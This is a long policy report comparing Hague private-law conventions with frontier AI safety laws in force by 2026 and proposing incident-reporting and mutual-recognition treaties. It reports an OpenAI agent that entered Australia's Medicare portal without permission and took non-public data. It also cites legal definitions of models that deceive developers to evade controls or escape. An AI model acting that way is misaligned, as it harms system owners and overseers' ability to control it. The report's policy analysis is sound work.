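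The third comparison is between the Apostille Convention and the 1980 Access to Justice Convention. The latter entitles people from one member country to legal aid in another on the same terms as local residents. It also stops courts from demanding a deposit for costs from claimants just because they are foreign or live abroad. In return, if a claimant loses, an order to pay costs can be enforced against them in their home country. The treaty uses Central Authorities and leaves each country's legal aid rules in place, so members need to change little of their law.

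It does ask governments to spend money on foreigners who cannot vote for them. The Apostille Convention saves work for officials and the millions of people who need documents abroad each year, and it costs governments little beyond lost consular fees. That difference probably matters more than the amount of law each treaty changes.

The HCCH concluded the Child Abduction Convention and the Access to Justice Convention on the same day, 25 October 1980, but the first has more than three times as many parties, so age cannot be the main reason for the gap. The Child Abduction Convention also requires far more of judges. But parents whose children have disappeared abroad attract news coverage and push their governments to act, while foreigners who need legal aid are scattered and have no comparable lobby. The HCCH's 1954 convention on civil procedure may also have reduced the need for the Access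 to Justice Convention. It covers some of the same ground, and Basedow counted 48 parties to it in January 2018.

### What the counts can support

A dozen treaties are too few to separate seven explanations, particularly because successful treaties tend to have several advantages at once. The Apostille Convention is easy to join, lets members decline treaty relations with particular states, serves many people and becomes more useful as more states join. Its success doesn't show how far it would have spread with only two or three of these advantages.

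The treaties were also concluded up to 58 years apart, and a slow start is a poor predictor of how many parties a treaty will eventually have. Seven years after conclusion, the 2005 Choice of Court Convention had one party, while the 2019 Judgments Convention had 34, most of them bound through the EU.

Membership is also a weak measure of how much a treaty is used. The Service Convention has only about a fifth more parties than the Evidence Convention, but Central Authorities reported thirteen times as many requests under the Service Convention in 2025. American judges can bypass the Evidence Convention, so a country's membership does not show that litigants depend on the treaty.

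## Frontier AI safety rules in force by the end of 2026

No treaty sets limits or tests for the most capable AI models. Governments have written their own rules, and the Western ones are based largely on promises AI companies had already made.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. It said that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, but it created no duties.

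Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies went further by promising to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would explain which risks the company would find intolerable, how it tests for them and what it does if a test finds one. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Breaking these promises carried no penalty.

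Lawmakers later made part of the practice compulsory. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states in its opening findings that the leading developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

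The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a provider above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

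The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 provides more, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires a written safety framework, a report to the Commission's AI Office on each model, and independent outside testing unless, for example, the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

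For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone under these provisions. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

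### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the first American statute aimed at frontier AI, has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

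SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

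A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, such as its risk thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. It must comply with that framework, so its promises become enforceable. But the law does not specify how strict the promises must be. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any for a particular model.

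When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. The act's first version defined large developers by the computing power they used. An amendment replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's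 *S. 8828*, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law.

The final version still adds duties of its own. A large developer must file a statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator, renew it every two years and help pay for the office. A privately held developer's statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. New York's framework must also describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, a phrase that California's law does not contain. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

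Illinois enacted the third of these laws in July 2026. It is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin only in January 2028.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and argues that they set a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The definitions and thresholds support the first view, while the audits, filings and reporting deadlines support the second. The question is still partly theoretical in December 2026 because only California's law is in force.

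### No federal law yet

Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law or overridden the state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to act. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because such work is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported.

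In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with the state laws. The draft would copy much of their content, including the 10^26 threshold, and add checks by licensed auditors every six months. For three years it would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how companies offer and use AI. The two are hard to separate, because a state rule about a chatbot's behaviour may force the company to train the model differently. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about dangerous AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

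In September, Senate negotiators considered a stronger plan that would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court, and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that relied on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

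In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the two candidates for majority leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and proposed a select committee on AI. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027. Until it legislates, the main federal arrangement for testing models before release is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order lets developers share models with the government for national security and cybersecurity checks.

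### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it covers ordinary uses of AI, with rules on labelling generated images and managing systems that affect people's health care and jobs. Its safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for incidents and send the results to the science ministry. Larger foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines, so developers faced little financial pressure to comply in December 2026.

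China has no single AI law. Since August 2023 its interim measures on generative AI have covered services offered to the public, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this works as an approval process for launching. Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

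These measures focus more on forbidden content than on catastrophic risk, and unlike California's law, they do not cover models that a company uses only internally. China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses loss of control over AI, but it is non-binding guidance.

Outside these jurisdictions, preparation is uneven. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study by a mostly Chinese group of institutions, examined public information about 24 countries up to the end of August. Most had suitable institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for controlling the deployment of risky systems or for sharing reports of incidents. Because the study used only public information, it may have missed work that governments keep confidential.

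### The duties compared

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Outside evaluation | Disclosure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (in force; fines since August 2026) | General-purpose models; presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Yes, under the Code | Yes | Yes under the Code, with exceptions | Reports to the AI Office; public summary of training content | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
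| California (in force) | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Yes, published | Yes, as the framework describes | Must disclose its extent | Public report at release; summaries on internal use to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | As in California | Yes, published and "in detail" | As in California | Must disclose its extent | As in California, plus a filing on ownership | $1 million, then $3 million |
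| Illinois (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Close to California's | Yes | Close to California's | Yearly independent audit | Close to New York's | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea (in force; fines suspended) | At least 10^26 operations, plus tests of technology and impact | Risk management system | Yes, throughout the system's life | No | Results to the ministry; labels on generated content | 30 million won |
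| China (in force) | Generative AI services open to the public; no computing threshold | Guidance only | Yes, for services that could influence opinion | Review by the authorities | Registration; labels on generated content | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and fines under other laws |

### One model, three sets of duties

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in the EU, California and South Korea in December 2026. The training compute is 30 times the EU threshold and three times the Californian and South Korean thresholds. The company has signed the EU Code, and the model meets South Korea's additional criteria.

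All three jurisdictions want the company to assess severe risks and manage them through a documented process. The company could therefore use the same experiments on whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and much of the same safety framework, in all three.

However, the rules differ in who receives the documents and what they cover. California requires the company to publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessments. The EU Code requires it to send the full documents to the AI Office and to publish summaries only where these help reduce risk. In Korea, the company submits the results directly to the ministry. The EU Code also requires the company to assess harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include. The company needs a representative in the EU and probably another in Korea. The EU requires a public summary of the training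 content, and an older California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

The timing differs too. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the EU threshold, which could happen during training, whereas Californians may first hear of the model on the day it is released.

The gap in penalties is larger still. The maximum EU fine would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. A single violation could cost $1 million in California, and the limit in Korea will be about $20,000 once fines begin. A company that had to choose would almost certainly assign its best compliance staff to the EU rules.

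These duties do not directly conflict, because no law forbids what another requires. California lets a company redact trade secrets and security details, so publishing there need not expose what the company gives EU regulators in confidence. The closest case to a conflict would be an order from the European Commission to withdraw the model, but the company could comply in Europe and keep selling in California. If it had released the model for download, though, copies would stay in circulation everywhere and the order would achieve much less.

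A smaller model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would be at five times the EU threshold but only half of California's and Korea's. The company would have safety duties in the EU but none under California's or Korea's frontier provisions.

### Which duties reward matching

Classifying these duties as coordination games or prisoner's dilemmas is an inference from the laws themselves. No source cited here compares the duties with Hague treaties.

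Agreeing on shared definitions and forms is close to a coordination game. Developers save work if "frontier model" means the same thing everywhere, regulators can compare developers' answers, and no state becomes less safe by adopting its neighbour's template. New York, for example, amended its law to drop its own definition and lower its penalties, bringing them nearer to California's, although no treaty or federal law required it to. But the EU and the American states have settled on different thresholds, and each now has companies and officials used to its own number. The Securities Convention met the same difficulty when the EU already had a different rule.

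When jurisdictions match their rules by copying one another, any of them can also easily undo the match. Illinois followed California's model and added audits within a year. Sweden's legislature could likewise change its copies of the 1902 Hague marriage rules.

Limits on training or release are closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A state that holds back its own companies bears the burden, while the reduction in risk benefits everyone. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) finds the same pattern in spending on preparedness for AI failures. He writes mainly about companies and agencies, but governments that see AI as a source of national power face a similar temptation. He also points to a clause in Anthropic's proposals that would let a developer lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without such safeguards.

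The more a state can get by breaking the bargain, the more it must value future gains for cooperation to last. In the earlier game of court judgments, a state got 4 in the year it broke the bargain, and cooperation could last if δ, the value today of a gain of 1 next year, was at least 1/3. If a state instead gets *T* in one year by going ahead while the other holds back, and the other numbers stay the same, cooperation needs δ to be at least (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1). If a year's lead in AI were worth 13 instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 10/12, or about 0.83, and a government focused on the next election might not be that patient.

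The calculation also assumes that each side notices when the other breaks the bargain. A court's refusal to enforce a judgment is public, but a training run happens inside a company's data centre. States may also disagree about how dangerous a given model is. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change in which players could pay to avoid a disaster. When they did not know where the danger point lay, contributions collapsed, even among players who preferred to cooperate.

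Rules tied to a market weaken this temptation. New York's law covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a company that moved its laboratory to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its New York customers. Such rules work for disclosure and audits, which cost little compared with the sales at stake. They work less well for a power to block releases, because the state's residents and firms would lose access to a model that people elsewhere could use.

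Outside evaluation poses both a coordination problem and a free-rider problem. Common standards for evaluators would save repeated work, but each state might hope that another would pay for the difficult tests.

### Summits and the United Nations

The summits that began at Bletchley have moved away from frontier safety. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi put more weight on access to AI and its benefits for developing countries. It ended with a voluntary declaration that the United States and China both endorsed. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

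In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can compare their policies. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Neither can adopt binding rules, so their influence depends on what governments choose to do at home.

The three largest powers in AI regulation disagree about going further:

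- **United States.** The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said so at the UN Security Council in September 2025 and again in New Delhi. Even if the new Congress passes strict domestic rules, the country cannot ratify a treaty without the president.
- **China.** Beijing wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its proposals stress shared standards and help for poorer countries more than enforceable limits on developers. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which sets out a similar UN-centred plan, blames export controls and "technological blockades" for shrinking the room for cooperation.
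- **European Union.** The EU already binds foreign companies that sell models in its market, and it has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. It is the most willing of the three to accept binding international rules, though it has less to lose from them, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

### The Hague Conference only monitors AI

The HCCH has taken no position on frontier AI safety. *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026), which its Permanent Bureau wrote in January for the governing Council, has three paragraphs on AI. HCCH staff observed the drafting of a UN model law on automated contracts, which makes clear that a contract can be valid even if software concluded it. The report lists questions that such contracts raise, such as where the parties are located when no one chose a court or a law. It mentions the EU AI Act as a source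 of disputes over contracts and liability, not for its duties on dangerous models.

The Permanent Bureau proposed to keep monitoring the subject if it has the resources, but its groups on central bank digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens take priority. Anything beyond monitoring, such as work on a legal framework, would need an express decision by the Council. The Council expects the next report in 2027. The HCCH's mandate covers private international law, so a regulator's order to withdraw a model would probably fall outside it.

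## Shared forms and contact authorities for AI safety reports

Governments could base an AI incident treaty on the Service Convention, with a standard form, an office in each state to receive it and narrow grounds for refusal. This would be the least demanding Hague model. The parallel is an inference, since the closest proposal, Mengesha's, borrows from public health and nuclear safety instead.

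### Four rules and a one-page form

Suppose 50 states agreed on the following:

- Each state names one office, which may be an existing agency, and gives it an address that staff watch day and night.
- If the office learns that an AI model has entered a computer system in another member state without permission, or has hurt people there, it sends that state's office a one-page form.
- It has 24 hours to send the form.
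- It may withhold the form only if sending it would threaten its own state's sovereignty or security. It may not refuse because its own law doesn't treat the event as an incident.

The form would have fields for the developer's name and a person to call, the dates of the event and its discovery, the affected system, whether the problem is continuing, and when the developer plans to announce it. Each state would still decide which developers to regulate, what they must test, and how large the fines are.

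The 24-hour limit comes from the International Health Regulations, which require every state to keep a contact point that can be reached at all times. Once officials judge that an outbreak may be an international emergency, they have 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization. Mengesha cites these rules as a model for AI, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents.

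He also warns that AI harms are harder to categorize than outbreaks or reactor faults. A cyberattack might disable the safety controls of a biology laboratory, for example, and belong under two headings. A form that records only what happened avoids some of this problem, but it doesn't help the receiving office judge how serious the incident is.

Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, infrastructure operators and public agencies would file advance plans for what they would do in given scenarios. He thinks this openness might improve coordination a good deal even without legal commitments. If OpenAI had filed a plan for what to do if an agent entered a foreign government's system, a reader might have noticed that the plan listed no contact in Canberra.

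### Three reporting duties, and none to a foreign government

The EU and California already require developers to report incidents, and New York will from January 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | Tampering with or theft of model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Close to California's |
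| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm; then regular updates | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The new office in the state's financial regulator |
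| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Close to California's |

None of the three requires a developer or a regulator to notify a foreign government. A report under the EU Code can reach authorities in several member states, so the AI Office already works somewhat like a shared contact point, but only inside the EU. California's emergency rule does not rule out a call to a foreign police force, but does not clearly require one. California's office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments.

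Elsewhere there is often no duty to report. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's approach. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October 2026 that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story.

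### The Medicare breach

The law they were discussing followed a breach on 19 June 2026, Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the dates.

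The table compares those dates with the ones a network of contact offices would have allowed. It assumes that OpenAI had 72 hours to report to an American office, as under New York's rule, that the American office had 24 hours to forward the form, and that Australia had named its National Cyber Security Coordinator as its contact.

| Step | What happened | With a contact network |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 19 June |
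| OpenAI's security team documents the incident | By 12 August | 12 August |
| OpenAI reports it | 10 September, to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 15 August, to the American office |
| An Australian official reads the report | 11 September | 16 August |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 20 August, if it again took four days |
| The National Cyber Security Coordinator learns of it | About 19 September | 16 August |

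With the network, the coordinator would have learned of the breach 34 days earlier. The network would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, which make up more than half of the 92-day delay. OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of past agent runs, and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. But OpenAI had documented the breach *by* 12 August, so it may have known earlier, in which case a deadline would have saved more time.

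Part of the delay occurred on the Australian side. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff read the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The agency also has a security operations centre that works around the clock. A directory with the right address would have fixed this part of the problem without a treaty.

The right-hand column also depends on OpenAI having a duty to tell an American office, and under American law it probably had none. The breach killed or injured no one and fell far short of California's definition of a catastrophic risk. New York's law has a similar trigger and was not in force. The EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days. It may not have covered an internal model or a breach this small, and the report would have gone to Brussels.

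No message would therefore have been sent in August under a treaty that left every trigger to national law. The Service Convention has the same weakness because national law decides when it applies, as the Volkswagen case showed. An AI treaty would need at least one common trigger, such as a model entering a system in another member state without permission. This would still be minimal harmonisation, but states would have to agree on more than a shared form and a contact authority.

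### Direct notice or a relay

Australia has chosen a different remedy. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. They include considering "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies that do not notify the government quickly. The government intends to introduce the law in 2027.

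Requiring developers to report directly to the Australian government is faster than relaying reports through an American office, and Australia can impose the requirement alone. This works because OpenAI wants Australian customers. A small country with few paying users has less leverage over a developer, and may have no AI law at all. Direct reporting could also mean that if an AI agent entered systems in thirty countries, its developer would face thirty forms and thirty deadlines while its engineers were trying to stop it.

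A treaty could let developers send reports directly to other countries as well as through their home government, much as the Service Convention permits service by post alongside its Central Authorities. The government relay would then matter mostly for countries that developers overlook, but it would depend on the home government, which is usually American or Chinese. A duty to pass on a one-page form is a much smaller commitment than a limit on training, but it would still be an international obligation, which the Trump administration might refuse on principle.

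### Forms that already exist

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 items under eight headings, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved, but only seven items are mandatory. The framework covers every kind of AI, from hiring software to driverless cars, and governments may adopt as much of it as they like.

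None of the three reporting duties requires developers to use it. In November 2025 the European Commission issued its own template for serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. Drafting a shared form is evidently easier than getting regulators to adopt it, because those that have already written their own have little reason to switch.

The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow it. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta or any Chinese developer. The answers describe a company's general practices for finding and managing risks, so they would not have alerted anyone to the Medicare breach.

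The apostille is no better designed than these forms, yet it spread. The difference is that a receiving country must accept an apostille and may not ask for further proof of the signature. An AI treaty could similarly require each regulator to accept the common form as a first notice and ask for anything more afterwards, which would give developers a reason to use it.

### Trade secrets, security and staff

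Even a short report may reveal something valuable, such as an unreleased model's ability to do things that rivals' models cannot. The Service Convention offers little guidance on protecting such information. It spread without a confidentiality rule, but the court papers it covers are meant for the opposing side and often become public. The Evidence Convention is a better guide because its Article 11 lets a witness refuse to answer if the law of either country involved gives them a privilege or duty to refuse.

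A similar clause would let a developer withhold anything that either country protects as a secret. Developers could mark everything secret, so the clause should not cover the basic facts on the form. Telling a foreign ministry which of its systems an agent entered, and when, does not reveal how the developer trained the model.

Developers might also fear that a regulator would use their own reports against them. Australia's review suggests protecting those who promptly report incidents or near misses, modelled on existing Australian rules that limit how officials may use information about cyber incidents. This could encourage early reports, but it could also shield a careless company. The review also suggests that officials consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

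A report about a weakness in a government system is useful to attackers until someone repairs the system. Under the Service Convention, papers go from one state to another, and no central body collects them. An incident treaty should work the same way and send technical details only to the affected state. Wider distribution would reveal the weakness to 49 offices that cannot fix it.

Under the Service Convention, the receiving state may refuse to deliver papers if doing so would infringe its sovereignty or security. With incident reports, the state that already holds the information would be the one wanting to refuse, perhaps because the model was doing classified work. Experience with the Hague conventions gives little assurance that this ground for refusal would stay narrow, since most parties to the Evidence Convention have declared limits on requests for pre-trial documents.

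The Hague record supports the third objection most strongly. After Australia announced its plans, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the experts who would test models and investigate incidents: "Where are those people in the plan?" The Service Convention lets each state staff its office as it likes, which keeps the cost of joining low but does not ensure that the office performs well.

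A deadline does not ensure that authorities act quickly, since courts routinely miss the Child Abduction Convention's six-week benchmark. The World Internet Conference found that countries were particularly weak at exchanging risk information across borders. For most countries, the safest choice of contact authority would be a national cyber-emergency team that already answers calls at night. It could forward a form on its first day, though it might need years to learn to assess AI models competently.

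### Thresholds in treaty text

If a treaty defined the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, as the EU, California and South Korea do, that threshold would normally bind each party until the party agreed to a new one. The existing thresholds are easier to revise. The European Commission can change the EU's by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and California's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether the state's definitions need updating.

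The Hague treaties of 1902 fixed nationality as the test in the same way, and governments that came to dislike the results had little choice but to leave. An outdated computing threshold would do less harm than a bad marriage rule, which could stop a couple from marrying. At worst, the threshold would lead to a missed or needless report. But it would probably go out of date much faster than the nationality test did, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training.

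The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed amount of computing power. This kind of definition stays current longer but leads to more disputes, as "habitual residence" has under the Child Abduction Convention.

The treaty may not need to define frontier AI for incident reports, because reporting could depend on what happened instead of how large the model was. But criminals also use AI to break into computers, and reporting every such attack would overwhelm the contact offices. Limiting reports to cases in which no person had told the model to break in would still cover the Medicare breach and exclude most ordinary crime. A developer could dispute what its user had asked for, so the form would have to go out before that was settled.

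## Reciprocity and the recognition of other states' AI safety assessments

A state only has to read a foreign incident form it receives, but if it recognizes a decision by a foreign court or regulator, it must give effect to that decision. Hague Conference conventions already require this for some decisions about AI.

### Damages can travel, fines cannot

Suppose a warehouse company in Montevideo buys an AI agent from a Paris developer to run its cranes, and the agent drives a crane into the shelving. A Uruguayan court orders the developer to pay €2 million. Uruguay and the EU both belong to the 2019 Judgments Convention, so the company can ask a French court to enforce the judgment. If the developer had to deliver the service in Uruguay, the contract probably supplies the link to Uruguay that Article 5 requires.

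A neighbouring firm whose goods lay under the shelves has no contract with the developer. It must rely on the link for injuries and property damage, which applies only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in Uruguay. The crane moved in Montevideo, but the developer trained the model in France and may have run it on servers there. The treaty text in *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* does not settle which act counts. The link covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property. An agent that copies a firm's customer files causes none of these, and the convention excludes privacy claims.

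Such victims may do better to sue in Paris. A French court can enforce its own judgment against the developer's French property, and because the developer has its seat in France, the winner can also seek enforcement in other states that are party to the convention. The convention does not help in this way against a developer in California, because the United States has not ratified it.

A government can also use the convention to collect damages, but Article 19 lets a state declare that it will not apply the convention to judgments in cases involving itself or its agencies. Other parties may then refuse that state's judgments to the same extent. A government whose own computers are a likely target would be worse off making this declaration, because other parties could refuse to enforce the damages it wins.

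The convention does not cover fines, because it excludes administrative matters. Even if the United States ratified it, the European Commission could not use it to collect an AI Act fine from a bank account in California.

The exclusion follows an old reluctance to enforce foreign public law. In *Holman v Johnson* (1775), the English judge Lord Mansfield wrote that no country takes notice of another's revenue laws. The House of Lords applied the idea in *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), rejecting India's claim for unpaid tax from a company that was winding up in London. The judges reasoned that collecting tax is an act of sovereign power that one state may not perform on another's territory, even through the other's courts.

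The US Supreme Court distinguished penal laws from compensatory ones in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). A New York law made directors who signed a false statement about their company's capital liable for its debts. A creditor won a judgment under this law, but Maryland's courts refused to enforce the judgment because they considered the law penal. The Supreme Court disagreed because the money went to the injured creditor, not the state. By that test, a foreign court could enforce damages for the victim of an AI accident but would probably refuse to collect a penalty owed to California.

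Governments can agree to help collect each other's fines, as many have done by treaty for taxes. Without such a treaty for AI, a regulator can collect a fine only where the developer has property, or by threatening to restrict its local sales.

### What a state would have to trust

Unlike a court judgment, which concerns past harm, a safety assessment is partly a prediction. A state that accepts a wrong assessment in place of its own may admit a dangerous model. Mutual recognition of assessments would therefore need agreed tests, trusted assessors, access to the model and a way to suspend recognition.

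It is hard to agree on how to test AI models, and two careful institutes could report different scores for the same model. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes how nine members of an international network of government institutes tested AI agents in 2025. One part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to look for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time. In a separate set of hacking tasks, one agent became less accurate when testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, while another barely changed. Faults in the test software affected 13–40% of the tasks that the agents failed.

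Even an agreed score needs interpretation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. The paper also cites the British institute's 2024 statement that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

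States could avoid some of this difficulty by recognising each other's measurements while making their own safety judgements. Britain could accept a South Korean finding that a model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks and still decide for itself whether that was too many. One can infer a parallel with the apostille, which certifies a signature but leaves the receiving clerk to judge the document.

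States would also need to agree on who may carry out assessments. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that an independent evaluator must be free of undue influence from developers and suppliers, and able to run tests, repeat them and keep doing so over time. Many governments would struggle to meet these conditions. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it examined were weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Even if recognition were mutual on paper, most assessments would probably come from a few well-equipped institutes.

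Access is harder to share. The deepest tests need a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and sometimes permission to retrain it. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run such tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction, because of the secrets involved. Other governments would then have to rely on results they could not reproduce. They would also have to trust a state's assessment of its own leading companies, where its judgment is most likely to be biased.

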